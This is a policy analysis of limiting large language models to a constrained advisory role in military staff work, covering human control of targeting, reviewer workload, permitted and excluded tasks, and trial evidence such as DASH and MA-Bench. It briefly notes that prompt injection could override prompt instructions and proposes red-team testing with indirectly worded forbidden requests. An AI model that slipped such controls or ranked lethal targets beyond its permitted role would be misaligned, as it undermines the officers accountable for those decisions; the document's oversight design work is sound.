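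The largest change under DiNapoli's standard would be that it covers software that isn't itself a weapon. In 2020 the US Army tested programs that combined sensor data, generated target coordinates and matched targets to weapons. Directive 3000.09 didn't apply to these programs because none was a weapon, but DiNapoli's standard would. Officials would also have to show that someone understood the system. If an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and its developers don't understand how it produces the list, DiNapoli finds no meaningful control, however carefully the analyst wrote the request. Investigators would look for responsibility at every stage. If a drone told to strike a man in a blue hat hit one in a yellow hat because it confused the colors, they would begin with its designers and testers.

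DiNapoli argues that people can control a system that processes more than they can read, just as a conductor can lead an orchestra without playing every instrument. But unlike a conductor, who can hear a wrong note, an officer reading a summary can't see a report that it left out.

The bigger difficulty is that DiNapoli allows earlier testing to make up for limited human review during use. On this view, a gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells can be under meaningful control because engineers programmed and tested its judgments. That is reasonable for shells in flight, but a command could use the same reasoning to claim that good test results make up for 20-second reviews of targets in a town. To prevent this, the Pentagon would need to decide how much review is still required for a given amount of testing, and DiNapoli deliberately leaves the standard flexible.

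### What makes approval effective

Reviewers need enough time to make the checks each decision requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until armed forces, among other steps, keep the speed and scale of these systems within their users' cognitive capacities. A command could apply that principle by limiting each reviewer's workload. At ten minutes per target, one person can review 48 targets in an eight-hour shift without a break, and any others would have to wait. Reviewers could spend less time on targets that need less checking. Suppose that, in the invented example, a separate check flags 200 of the 1,000 targets as doubtful, including 40 of the 50 errors. If reviewers spend ten minutes on each flagged target and 20 seconds on each of the rest, they need about 38 hours and let 16 errors through. The saving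 depends on the flags being accurate.

Reviewers also need information from outside the software's output. If two reviewers each independently catch 80 percent of 50 errors, two errors pass both. If both read the same faulty summary, the second may miss all ten that the first missed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Their own experiment suggests having the reviewer look at the original image and record what it shows before seeing the software's label.

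Reviewers must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the organization is at fault, not the individual. A reviewer who must justify every refusal in writing but can approve with one click will tend to approve. For attacks that can wait, a request should lapse if nobody answers it in time. Commanders also shouldn't rate reviewers by how many targets they approve.

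Finally, reviewers have to learn when they were wrong. This is difficult because serious errors may be rare and investigations can take months. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Airport security agencies address this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, then telling them whether they caught each one. A headquarters could similarly plant known errors among the machine's recommendations, with a separate safeguard to remove them before any order went out. If a section caught 40 of 50 planted errors in March and only 15 of 50 in June, its commander could reduce the workload before a real error got through.

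## What limits would define a constrained advisory role?

A constrained advisory role limits an LLM to a list of permitted staff tasks and gives it no authority to decide or act. The list includes only tasks whose output an officer has time to check against other information, because people catch more of a machine's errors under those conditions. Any other use needs separate approval, since a list of prohibitions would miss uses that nobody had thought of.

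### Permitted tasks

| Task | Example | How an officer checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find doctrine and past orders | Find every order since May that closed the coast road | Open the linked passages |
| Summarize named documents | Write two lines on each of eleven intelligence reports | Compare the lines with the reports |
| Draft in a fixed format | Turn the commander's decision into a warning order | Compare each entry with the decision |
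| Check a plan for omissions | List tasks in the division's order that the brigade's plan doesn't assign | Look up each task in both documents |
| Argue against a plan people have written | Give six ways the enemy could stop the aid convoys | Judge each objection on its merits |

The officer can check the output of the first four tasks against a document. There is no such document for checking an objection to a plan, but a bad objection takes only a few minutes to dismiss. Planning experiments at the Marine Corps' staff college support including this task. An article in War on the Rocks reports that LLMs there were most obviously useful for divergent thinking, which means coming up with new possibilities instead of choosing among them. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, describes a similar effort at the Army's staff college, where students met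 during a November 2025 exercise to review and validate the enemy reactions that an AI had generated.

Two of these tasks can give false reassurance. If the LLM finds no omissions, the plan may still have some, and six weak objections don't show that a plan is sound. Officers should therefore use both outputs to supplement their own review.

The list doesn't include developing courses of action. At an April 2026 exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, each staff section in Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade had its own bot trained on military doctrine, but the brigade did not use AI to develop plans either, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Bell's reason was that LLMs "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Better models or mapping tools could remove that weakness. A longer-lasting reason to keep LLMs out of planning is that every plan accepts some risks to avoid others, and an LLM that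 writes the first version sets those tradeoffs before the commander has considered them.

### Excluded tasks

The LLM may not nominate or rank targets. A ranking depends on how much each target matters to the commander's plan, and the order of the list determines which targets people examine first. The rule has to cover the purpose of a request as well as its wording, since an officer who asks for "the ten most important sites in these reports" is asking for a target list.

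This exclusion would rule out a use that has reportedly already occurred. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that on the first day of the Iran campaign, US Central Command relied on Claude, running inside Maven, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets. The unnamed source described a smaller role, in which Claude helped with intelligence reports while people chose the targets. Official policy is also moving away from such a limit. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents obtained by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

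A constrained advisory role excludes estimating civilian harm. An LLM could write "four civilians" without doing any of the calculations that specialists use, and the number would still look like a measurement. The LLM may still find all the reports that mention residents and pass them to the specialists.

It also may not recommend an attack, because that would combine all these judgments in one sentence that a busy commander could simply approve. Finally, it may not send anything to a weapon or unit. The network should enforce this last limit by giving the LLM's account no outgoing connection, since prompt injection could override an instruction in the prompt.

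### Working rules

People write the estimate of the situation before they consult the LLM, so that they have their own view to compare with its output. A page of time-stamped notes would be enough. The practitioner article *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (From the Green Notebook, 2025) instead recommends using LLMs earlier, to speed up the staff work that comes before a planning team first meets. That would save effort, but at a stage when the staff knows least and a wrong idea is hardest to notice.

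Every statement in the output links to the paragraph it came from. Ordinary software can confirm that the paragraph exists, but a person has to confirm that it supports the statement. The Army's doctrine writers already follow a demanding version of this rule. Their director, Richard Creed, said that "humans will review every line" an LLM produces for accuracy, and that this only works if those people know their jobs (Stenson, *Army embraces AI to speed knowledge to force*).

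The model also flags missing sources, but it can't do this reliably alone because its input may not show that a report should exist. The staff therefore keeps a list of the documents each task requires, such as the current no-strike list and that morning's ammunition reports, and a conventional program marks any that are absent or out of date. The model then has to leave the corresponding part of its draft blank. Otherwise it may fill the gap from general knowledge, as some models did in the test that used maps and orders from a training operation.

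A named officer signs each product and is responsible for its content. The Army already applies this principle to some of its publications. *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness*, a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on using chatbots in planning, includes a disclaimer that acknowledges the use of AI and leaves responsibility for all information and conclusions with the human authors.

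The system logs the documents it received, the model version, the draft and every edit. If a wrong statement reaches a commander, investigators can tell whether it came from an old file, the LLM or an officer's correction. The log will contain some of the headquarters' most sensitive material in one place, so it needs the same protection as the original documents.

The last rule is that the staff must be able to do all of its work without the LLM. Power and communications fail in war, and a supplier can disappear for reasons unrelated to any battle. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him admitting that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".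 Using several suppliers reduces this risk, but it doesn't help if the staff has forgotten how to write orders without an LLM.

### Drafting an order for a partner nation

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest using an LLM to prepare versions of air orders that can be released to partner nations, a role they consider narrow enough to minimize hallucination. The main air tasking order has a rigid format that existing software can produce, so an LLM would be more useful for the special instructions, which explain procedures and airspace rules to pilots in ordinary language. Their evidence that AI tools can apply release rules comes from interviews and Palantir's advertising, so a unit would need to test the idea before relying on it.

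In this invented example, American and partner helicopters will carry supplies to the town at the end of the aid road. The LLM receives the American special instructions, the rules on what may be released to that partner, and a list of approved substitute wordings. It drafts the partner's version, with each paragraph linked to its original. A tester has altered one of the times given in the draft to see whether the unit notices.

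| Paragraph | American original | Release rule | Draft for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Cross the river between 0600 and 0640, below 500 feet. | Release unchanged | Cross the river between 0600 and 0640, below 500 feet. |
| 13 | Stay out of Zone Amber from 0610 to 0650. Artillery will fire through it. | Release unchanged | Stay out of Zone Amber from 0610 to 0630. Artillery will fire through it. |
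| 14 | A drone on the north bank can locate enemy radios up to 12 kilometers away. | US only; use the substitute wording | Coalition surveillance covers the north bank. |

The planted error is in paragraph 13. A partner crew that relied on it could fly through artillery fire at any time in the last 20 minutes of the closure. To catch errors like this, a conventional program checks that every time, height and place name in the draft appears in the linked original. It finds no "0630" in the original paragraph 13, so it blocks the draft. An operations officer opens both versions and restores "0650", and the log records the correction.

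The same program would miss a leak. If the LLM had written that surveillance covered the north bank "up to 12 kilometers away", the program would have accepted the number because it matched the original paragraph 14, even though the partner isn't allowed to see it. A second program therefore checks that each restricted paragraph contains only its approved substitute. The foreign disclosure officer, who has authority to approve releases to other countries, then reads the whole draft beside the original. The officer also considers what the paragraphs reveal together, since a reader might work out the drone's position from several details that are harmless separately.

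After the operations officer confirms that the instructions are accurate, the foreign disclosure officer signs one version of the document for release to one recipient. Any later change cancels the signature. A person sends the signed document because the LLM has no connection to the partner's network.

The example also suggests giving the LLM less to do. Software could have copied paragraphs 12 and 13 exactly and inserted the approved wording in paragraph 14. The LLM would be useful only where a paragraph mixes releasable and secret information and nobody has approved substitute wording. The disclosure officer would have to check those paragraphs most carefully.

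Research on automatic classification supports keeping that officer. *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (Gelbard and Hamilton, September 2025) tested language models on declassified government documents. The best model correctly identified just over 70 percent of the top secret documents and gave the rest a lower classification. It was much smaller than current LLMs, and Gelbard and Hamilton caution that their training data was limited and their human labels were uncertain. A current model might do much better, but a single missed paragraph could still expose a source.

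The Pentagon has begun a related but more ambitious project. In an October 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to start within six months. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes the problems ACME is meant to solve, including high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) had reported on the rollout by late November.

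If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made. It would fit the constrained role if it stored those officials' decisions, but not if it made the decisions itself. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce labeling mistakes and speed up sharing with allies. He also warned that it could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary might obtain the information through a partner with weaker security.

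### Where practitioners would allow more

In his Modern War Institute article, Jesse Crifasi, the retired targeting officer, describes uses for AI in all four phases of the Army's targeting method. AI would help predict the enemy's plans and prioritize the means of attack in the decide phase, recognize targets in the detect phase, match weapons to targets in the deliver phase and estimate damage in the assess phase. The constrained role would exclude an LLM from most of this work.

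The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Crifasi mainly proposes other kinds of software. One is logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each factor a weight people can read. He cites a study that rejected random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, because their targeting solutions couldn't be explained. Crifasi calls this lack of explanation a legal showstopper, since commanders are accountable for necessity and proportionality. An LLM would have trouble meeting the same requirement, because its stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

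Crifasi also wants doctrine to specify when a person must intervene, but he leaves most of those points for others to define. He describes commanders as the final arbiters of lethal force, yet calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop", which wouldn't require their prior approval. A written list of permitted and excluded tasks would avoid this ambiguity.

In another Modern War Institute article, officers who used AI in a training rotation follow Army doctrine in leaving the commander to frame the problem, choose the general approach and accept risk. They would let AI support the staff's work, which includes comparing options. Comparing options is too broad a task for the constrained role. An LLM may tabulate the fuel each plan needs, but if it scores the plans, the weights it uses could determine the commander's choice.

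The Australian article on The Cove goes furthest, because it accepts that a model will recommend strikes and asks how a commander should respond. It drafts five procedures for units to adapt:

1. The operator reads out the recommendation, the model's confidence score, the model's name and a warning about the origin of its data. The commander acknowledges each one aloud.
2. The operator flags a target if the training data are suspect or the model has changed recently. The flag adds paperwork and a later review but doesn't stop the strike.
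3. A second officer must approve strikes above a set level of risk.
4. The legal officer asks five set questions, beginning with whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI".
5. Every strike based on an AI recommendation leaves a record for later review.

The legal officer's first question is the most useful part of these procedures because it can reveal when only the software's output supports a target. But in the article's scenario, the commander has ninety seconds and the legal officer thirty, which leaves six seconds for each of the five questions. The scenario's confidence score of 0.94 can't show whether the model was working from an old file. These procedures would be better than having none, as in the article, but they can't make up for evidence that nobody has had time to collect.

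A staff using the constrained role could still adopt several of these measures. Every draft could carry the model's name and a warning about old or partner-supplied data, and the log could easily include the record for later review. The second officer would be valuable for any draft that goes to another country.

### Speed, drift and the influence of summaries

One objection is that these limits sacrifice the speed that makes AI worth having. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is already pursuing an agent that would offer commanders new target options "within seconds". *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, from the Army War College, argues that using such tools only to speed up old processes will waste their potential, as armies first did with the tank and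 the airplane.

A headquarters that follows these rules would produce target lists more slowly than one that lets an LLM write them. It would keep much of the speed that automation provides elsewhere, since the limits don't apply to missile defenses or to scheduling algorithms that assign aircraft. The comparison with tanks is a good reason to keep testing wider uses. The War College article recommends testing them in war games and experiments at military schools, where a bad recommendation would not get anyone killed. A unit could add a task to the permitted list once such trials showed that officers could check the results.

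Gradual expansion of AI's role is harder to prevent. An officer who is allowed to ask for a summary could soon be asking which building looks most suspicious. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that incentives, automation bias and political pressure undermine human oversight even where it formally meets the rules. Some incentives already encourage this expansion. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in a product unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another described getting far more done at home with a personal subscription to Claude than on government systems.

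Blocking forbidden requests in the approved tool helps only if officers use that tool. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon has also offered ChatGPT for unclassified work since August, so officers may be able to open a general chatbot in another window. No public study shows how long a staff keeps to limits like these. Commanders would have to assume that compliance will slip somewhat over time and check for it.

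The objection that a summary already shapes the decision is largely correct, though nobody yet knows how strong the effect is. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe the true effect of generative AI on human thinking and decisions as unexplored, although the Army has experimented with the technology in planning for several years.

Two limits on the role can reduce this influence. The LLM must write a separate entry for each named document instead of merging them, and no summary may replace the originals in the file a commander reads before an attack. In the water tanker example, the ninth report, which mentioned the water deliveries, would have its own entry and link. The entry might still omit the deliveries, but the commander's file would include the report itself.

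### Testing compliance

A unit could begin by having an inspector draw 50 products at random from the log and check whether the human estimate came first, whether each link supported its statement and whether the officer who signed had time to read the draft. At 250 words a minute, a 2,000-word order takes eight minutes to read, so a signature 40 seconds after the officer opened the file shows that the officer did not check it properly. The inspector would also look for finished products missing from the log, since their authors may have used another chatbot.

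Testers could then send the system 100 forbidden requests in varied and indirect wording. If the system blocked all of them, the unit could be 95 percent confident that it would let through fewer than about three in 100 requests of the same kind. Testers could also remove a required document and check whether the system left a gap in the draft or filled it with a guess.

Measuring how summaries influence officers requires an experiment. Forty officers could review the same strike request, 20 with only the eleven original reports and 20 with the LLM's summaries as well. If 15 officers in the first group questioned the truck's identity and only eight in the second did, the unit would have good reason to stop using summaries for that task.

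The last test is to switch the LLM off without warning during an exercise and have the staff complete a plan. Planning will probably take longer. If officers can't find the current orders or have forgotten how to write an annex, the staff has become dependent on the tool and needs to practice without it.

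## Which staff tasks would improve, and by how much?

A staff that practices without its LLM also learns how long each task takes by hand, which it needs to know to judge what the tool saves. The saving is the time by hand minus the time spent preparing data, running the tool, checking the output and correcting it. Published figures often cover only the running time. The U.S. Air Force's *From weeks to minutes*, for example, reports that an AI tool writes the first draft of a flight-test planning document in under a minute, a task that used to take several people hours. If three people took three hours each and one engineer now spends two hours checking the draft, the tool saves seven of the nine hours of work. If the engineer has to redo the calculations, most of that saving disappears.

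Shared data and scheduling algorithms, which don't require an LLM, would also give a headquarters many of the gains that supporters of military AI expect.

### Ammunition resupply

In their study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two tasks in detail. Their figures are projections because nobody has built the systems they propose.

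The first task, keeping artillery units supplied with ammunition, has four steps. Planners first forecast how much the guns will need. Maven already holds the current and planned targets, so software could calculate much of the forecast from those. Planners then collect data on each unit's stocks and rate of fire, currently from status reports that are often incomplete or wrong. An Army software project called LOG TAK is meant to make these reports digital and more accurate.

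In the third step, logistics officers check the units' figures, find depots with the right ammunition and write an order. If the depots' stocks were in the same system, software could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to release at any time. The last step is the delivery plan, which depends on trucks, drivers, passable roads and the commanders whose areas the trucks will cross. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect routing algorithms like those parcel companies use to produce this plan in minutes.

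Suppose a battery has 400 shells at 0800 and fires 75 an hour. It will run out at 1320, so if a delivery takes three hours, the order has to go out by 1020. Planners who have only the morning report can't know this, but with a live count they could work it out within the first hour. The calculation is one division and one subtraction, so it doesn't require an LLM. An LLM could convert a hastily typed message into a stock entry, though a digital form would be more reliable.

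The comparison with parcel companies is strongest for routing, because the mathematics is the same. But those companies have complete, current data on their own vehicles, and their drivers don't face enemy fire. The Army is still developing maps that account for rough ground and enemy threats. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope for savings on the scale claimed for Maven, which is said to let 20 people do the work of 2,000, but they don't estimate how many staff hours resupply takes now or would take with AI.

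### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

Their second case gives firmer numbers, because doctrine sets the hours for each stage.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day starts | Projected change | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Not estimated | None proposed |
| Develop and rank targets | 60 to 36 | Faster, no figure | One shared target database |
| Match weapons to targets | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Less time spent calling units, no figure | Shared data on weapons, aircraft and crews |
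| Allocate aircraft | 12 to 18 of those 30 hours | A few hours, including review | Scheduling algorithms |
| Write and send the orders | 18 to 12 | Little more than review time | Existing document software, plus an LLM for free text |

The estimate of 12 to 18 hours for allocation comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco checked it against a 2024 Air Force manual and found that the processes and timelines were about the same.

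Even if these projections are right, the 72-hour cycle would take 52 to 58 hours, provided that no other stage caused a delay. Allocation would take three hours, saving the staff 9 to 15 hours, and writing the orders would take one hour, saving another five. Cutting the cycle to a day would require faster target development, which is the work of the analysts who verify what each target is.

Scheduling software might help more with late changes. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day, and adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which affects tankers, escorts and timings throughout the plan. Planners rarely have time to work through all those effects by hand. An algorithm could do so quickly and show them which missions each option would disrupt.

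Experienced people would still match weapons to targets, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend, but they could use the shared data to see which weapons, aircraft and crews are available.

An LLM would contribute most in the final stage, by drafting the special instructions for pilots. That stage takes six hours, so even instant writing would shorten the cycle by at most 8 percent. After the missions, an LLM could also help staff process the pilots' reports. Both uses fit the constrained role if an officer can compare the text with its source.

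### Looking up doctrine and drafting text

Finding a passage in a manual is among the safest uses of an LLM, but researchers have barely measured how much it helps a staff. The closest evidence is a Brazilian pilot study by Dantas and colleagues, which gave four image analysts and an offline model the same ten-question test.

The paper's abstract describes the system as matching "the human score" of 8 out of 10, but only one of the four analysts scored 8; the other three answered every question correctly. The system's time of 7.1 minutes was for answers without justifications. When the researchers asked for a short justification of each answer, which an officer would need to check it, the same model took 20.3 minutes. This was 23 percent less than the analysts' average, but the analyst who scored 8 finished in 15 minutes. A more powerful computer would narrow that gap, because the model was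 too large for the laptop's graphics memory.

None of the analysts used the AI, so the pilot doesn't show whether it would have helped them. The analysts also wrote a reconnaissance report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7. Dantas and colleagues plan to repeat that task with the AI, which would give a much more useful result because it would measure a person and a tool working together.

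LLMs could also help write training scenarios. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the University of Southern California and the Army's Command and General Staff College. An instructor who wants students to practice a river crossing has to invent the forces, find suitable terrain, explain how the war began and write a full set of orders. The researchers divided this work into three groups. An LLM would do routine rewriting by itself, a person would verify its more complex products, and people would lead work that needed creative judgment, with the LLM suggesting options.

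The researchers tried the method on two products with GPT-4o, using an existing human-written scenario as the standard. One agent predicted where units would be at a given time, and the system then described their movements in the language of an order. Early attempts to describe the map in words failed because the model confused directions and misread the layout. The researchers improved its reasoning by giving it simplified drawings of only the relevant units and obstacles.

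The project is a proof of concept and doesn't establish how many hours a scenario writer would save. The constrained role also doesn't permit moving units on a map. A commander could reasonably approve this use separately for training, because a mistake would waste students' time but wouldn't move real troops.

The staff college's November 2025 exercise, in which students reviewed AI-generated enemy reactions, fits the role more easily. It was a teaching exercise rather than a controlled trial, so it doesn't show whether the students' plans improved.

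### Mission analysis

Researchers have measured models more thoroughly on mission analysis. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 models for the company Scale AI. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and sometimes contradictory documents. The models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another LLM graded them against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that the experts had also written.

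Four trained planners graded a sample for comparison. The LLM grader matched their majority grade 78 percent of the time, excluding ties. The planners agreed only moderately with one another, so small differences between models mean little.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right, including credit for mistakes it avoided. Across the main test, models met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when they had to infer a planning judgment. They met only 31 percent when they had to identify what the commander would need to know before deciding, their worst result.

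At least six in ten failures were omissions. For example, one set of documents listed seven partner governments in a table. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". An officer proofreading the brief would find nothing false in that phrase but couldn't tell from it which governments to call. The briefs also contained about four listed mistakes each, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact.

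A second score weights requirements by importance. A critical requirement is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a minor one 2, and each mistake loses 5 or 9. A brief that earns 11 of 16 possible points but makes one 5-point mistake scores (11 − 5) / 16, or about 0.38. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.08 without the word limit, so the limit explains some of the missing content.

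The study had no human-written briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write each one. A tired staff might miss a third of the requirements too. But the results are still a good reason not to let an LLM write the first mission analysis, a task the constrained role already leaves to people.

An LLM with these scores could still be useful as a second reader. If a staff had missed ten facts that the documents state outright, an LLM that found such facts at its average rate would recover about six. It would recover only three of ten missed inferences, and fewer in both cases if it tends to miss the same things as people. The staff would also have to reject its false alarms. The LLM may also stop working without warning, as Claude Fable 5.1 did when its content filter cut off nine briefs in mid-sentence.

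### Drafting courses of action

Drafting possible plans has produced the most striking results, but the constrained role excludes it. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built an early example, COA-GPT, at the Army Research Laboratory. They gave GPT-4 models some doctrine, a mission to cross a river and a list of the units on both sides. The models produced plans in seconds, and the researchers ran those plans in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*.

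Goecks and Waytowich report that an LLM produced better plans than a human expert and other AI methods, and did so faster. The game awarded 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and deducted 10 for each retreat or friendly loss. Losing one tank company to destroy one enemy company therefore left the score unchanged. The enemy followed a fixed script, and the human feedback consisted of the same two prewritten corrections each time. The 2024 experiment showed that an LLM could produce a plan that software could carry out, but it provides little evidence about whether the plan would work against an enemy who adapts.

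The US Air Force has since compared AI tools with military personnel in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In two-week events in Las Vegas, companies and Air Force programmers build tools, and military crews try them in simulated operations. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, linked several tools.

| Trial | Task | Without AI | With AI |
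|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Varied problems, such as striking a target or refueling aircraft | Baseline for comparison | Seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Plan operations that combine air, space, cyber and other forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
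| MASH, 2026 | Identify a situation, match forces to it and draft plans | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time, by one officer's account |

In DASH 1, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force reported that machine errors were on par with human errors. But the staff had already practiced by the time they used the AI, which may explain some of the reported speedup. Having half the crews start with the AI would have shown how much.

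The AI in DASH 2 planned quickly but made subtle mistakes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, said not all the AI's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a heat-seeking weapon proposed for a cloudy day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want an experienced person to choose the weapon because of details like this.

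The U.S. Department of War (the Defense Department's name for itself since September 2025) gave a more favorable account, describing the software's accuracy as on par with people's. It added that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Both accounts can be true if people made as many mistakes as the software. The possible correction suggests that developers can fix some errors once specialists have found them.

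The strongest claim for AI comes from DASH 3, in which crews from the United States, Canada and Britain tested tools from seven teams. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the Air Force, reports that the best tool's plans were twice as likely to be viable as plans made by people. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and the article doesn't give the criteria or the number of plans.

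Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the program, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the crews under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The published comparison is also between the best tool and people's typical results, which favors the tool.

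Ohlund attributes the gap to memory. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons data, but under pressure the people forgot or misremembered much of it. A tool that looked up a missile's range on request, or checked a finished plan against the data, might have prevented many of those errors without writing any plans. The Air Force could test this by adding a group of officers who write their own plans with such a tool.

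Later trials have added little evidence on quality. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that the Air Force was still analyzing the MASH data. The figure of five or six tasks came from one captain, who compared the event with the team's work a week earlier. After another trial in 2026, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quoted a researcher who said a well-designed tool can free up operators' attention, but gave no performance figures. The Air Force hasn't published how much of the work LLMs did in any of these trials. More generally, Park and colleagues note that secrecy limits public testing of complete planning systems.

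### What the constrained role gives up

If the DASH 3 results held in operations, a staff that wrote its own plans would take about 18 minutes longer on each problem than one that used AI, and would produce fewer workable plans. That delay would hardly matter to a division that plans over two days, but it would matter a great deal if a missile had damaged an airfield and the aircraft due to land there had half an hour of fuel left.

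The role restricts only LLMs, so an ordinary scheduling algorithm could still propose new airfields for those aircraft, using rules that people had approved. The restriction would do more harm on unfamiliar problems that combine several kinds of forces, where no such algorithm exists and few officers know all the systems involved. If officers with a lookup tool came close to 97 percent in a new trial, excluding AI-written plans would do little harm. If they stayed near 48 percent, a commander would have a strong reason to let an LLM draft plans for such problems, with specialists checking each plan.

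The percentage of time saved would also be smaller for the whole process than for the single step. Ohlund's team divides the work of producing an executable plan into 13 steps, and DASH 3 tested one. If all the steps took equally long, doing that one instantly would save about 8 percent of the total time.

### Checking, data preparation and lost skill

Checking AI-generated plans can use up much of the time saved in drafting them. An officer who spent two minutes on each of the ten plans in DASH 2 would need 20 minutes, longer than the crews took to write three plans themselves. The officer would have more plans to choose from but would save no time. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Spending ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would take almost 17 hours, so in practice software would have to select which ones a person saw.

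Better plans reduce this burden but don't remove it. If each plan has a 97 percent chance of being viable and errors are independent, a set of ten still has a 26 percent chance of including at least one that won't work. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to notice. An officer could miss that an otherwise sound plan uses a heat-seeking weapon on a cloudy day.

The headline times also exclude data preparation. The company behind the 97 percent result had standardized all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The crews worked with a fixed set of unclassified documents. A wartime headquarters would have to repeat some of that preparation whenever a unit sent a report in a new format, and security officials might need months to approve new software for classified networks.

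Loss of skill would be the slowest harm to appear. Officers who write an estimate or an order have to read the documents, notice what is missing and settle disagreements with other sections. If they only correct an LLM's drafts, they may learn less about the operation and gradually get worse at planning. Junior officers are at greater risk because they may never learn to draft well. Doctors' detection rates fell after clinics began using AI, which suggests that experienced people can lose skill too, but nobody has published a similar measurement for military staffs.

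Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton proposed a study of AI supervisors' skills. To be useful, the study would have to test how well officers work without the software, not just ask them whether they feel less capable. It would have to test them before their units adopt the software and again a year or two later, and compare them with officers in units that had not adopted it.

A staff can limit the loss by continuing to do some of the work by hand. If a headquarters writes 20 orders a month and an LLM saves two hours on each after checking, writing four of them without it would reduce the monthly saving from 40 hours to 32. Commanders may be reluctant to give up even those eight hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster tools can lead commanders to cut people and time from complex judgments, which would leave the force less able to cope when the system fails.

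### Gains by task

In this table, "outside the role" marks work that the constrained advisory role doesn't allow an LLM to do.

| Task | Likely gain | Strength of evidence | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passage in doctrine | Minutes per question | Weak: one pilot, in which the analysts did not use the AI | Open the cited passage |
| Write special instructions and partner versions | Part of a six-hour stage | Projection only | Compare each paragraph with its source |
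| Draft routine documents | Possibly hours, minus checking | Weak: drafting time only | Confirm every figure and requirement |
| Look for gaps in a mission analysis | Some missed facts recovered, with no proven time saving | Good on the models' ability, none on the benefit to staffs | Look up each suggested addition |
| Suggest enemy reactions in a war game | More possibilities to consider | Weak: classroom use | Judge each reaction on its merits |
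| Write training scenarios (partly outside the role) | Fewer hours of writing, amount unknown | Weak: proof of concept | Instructor reviews the scenario before use |
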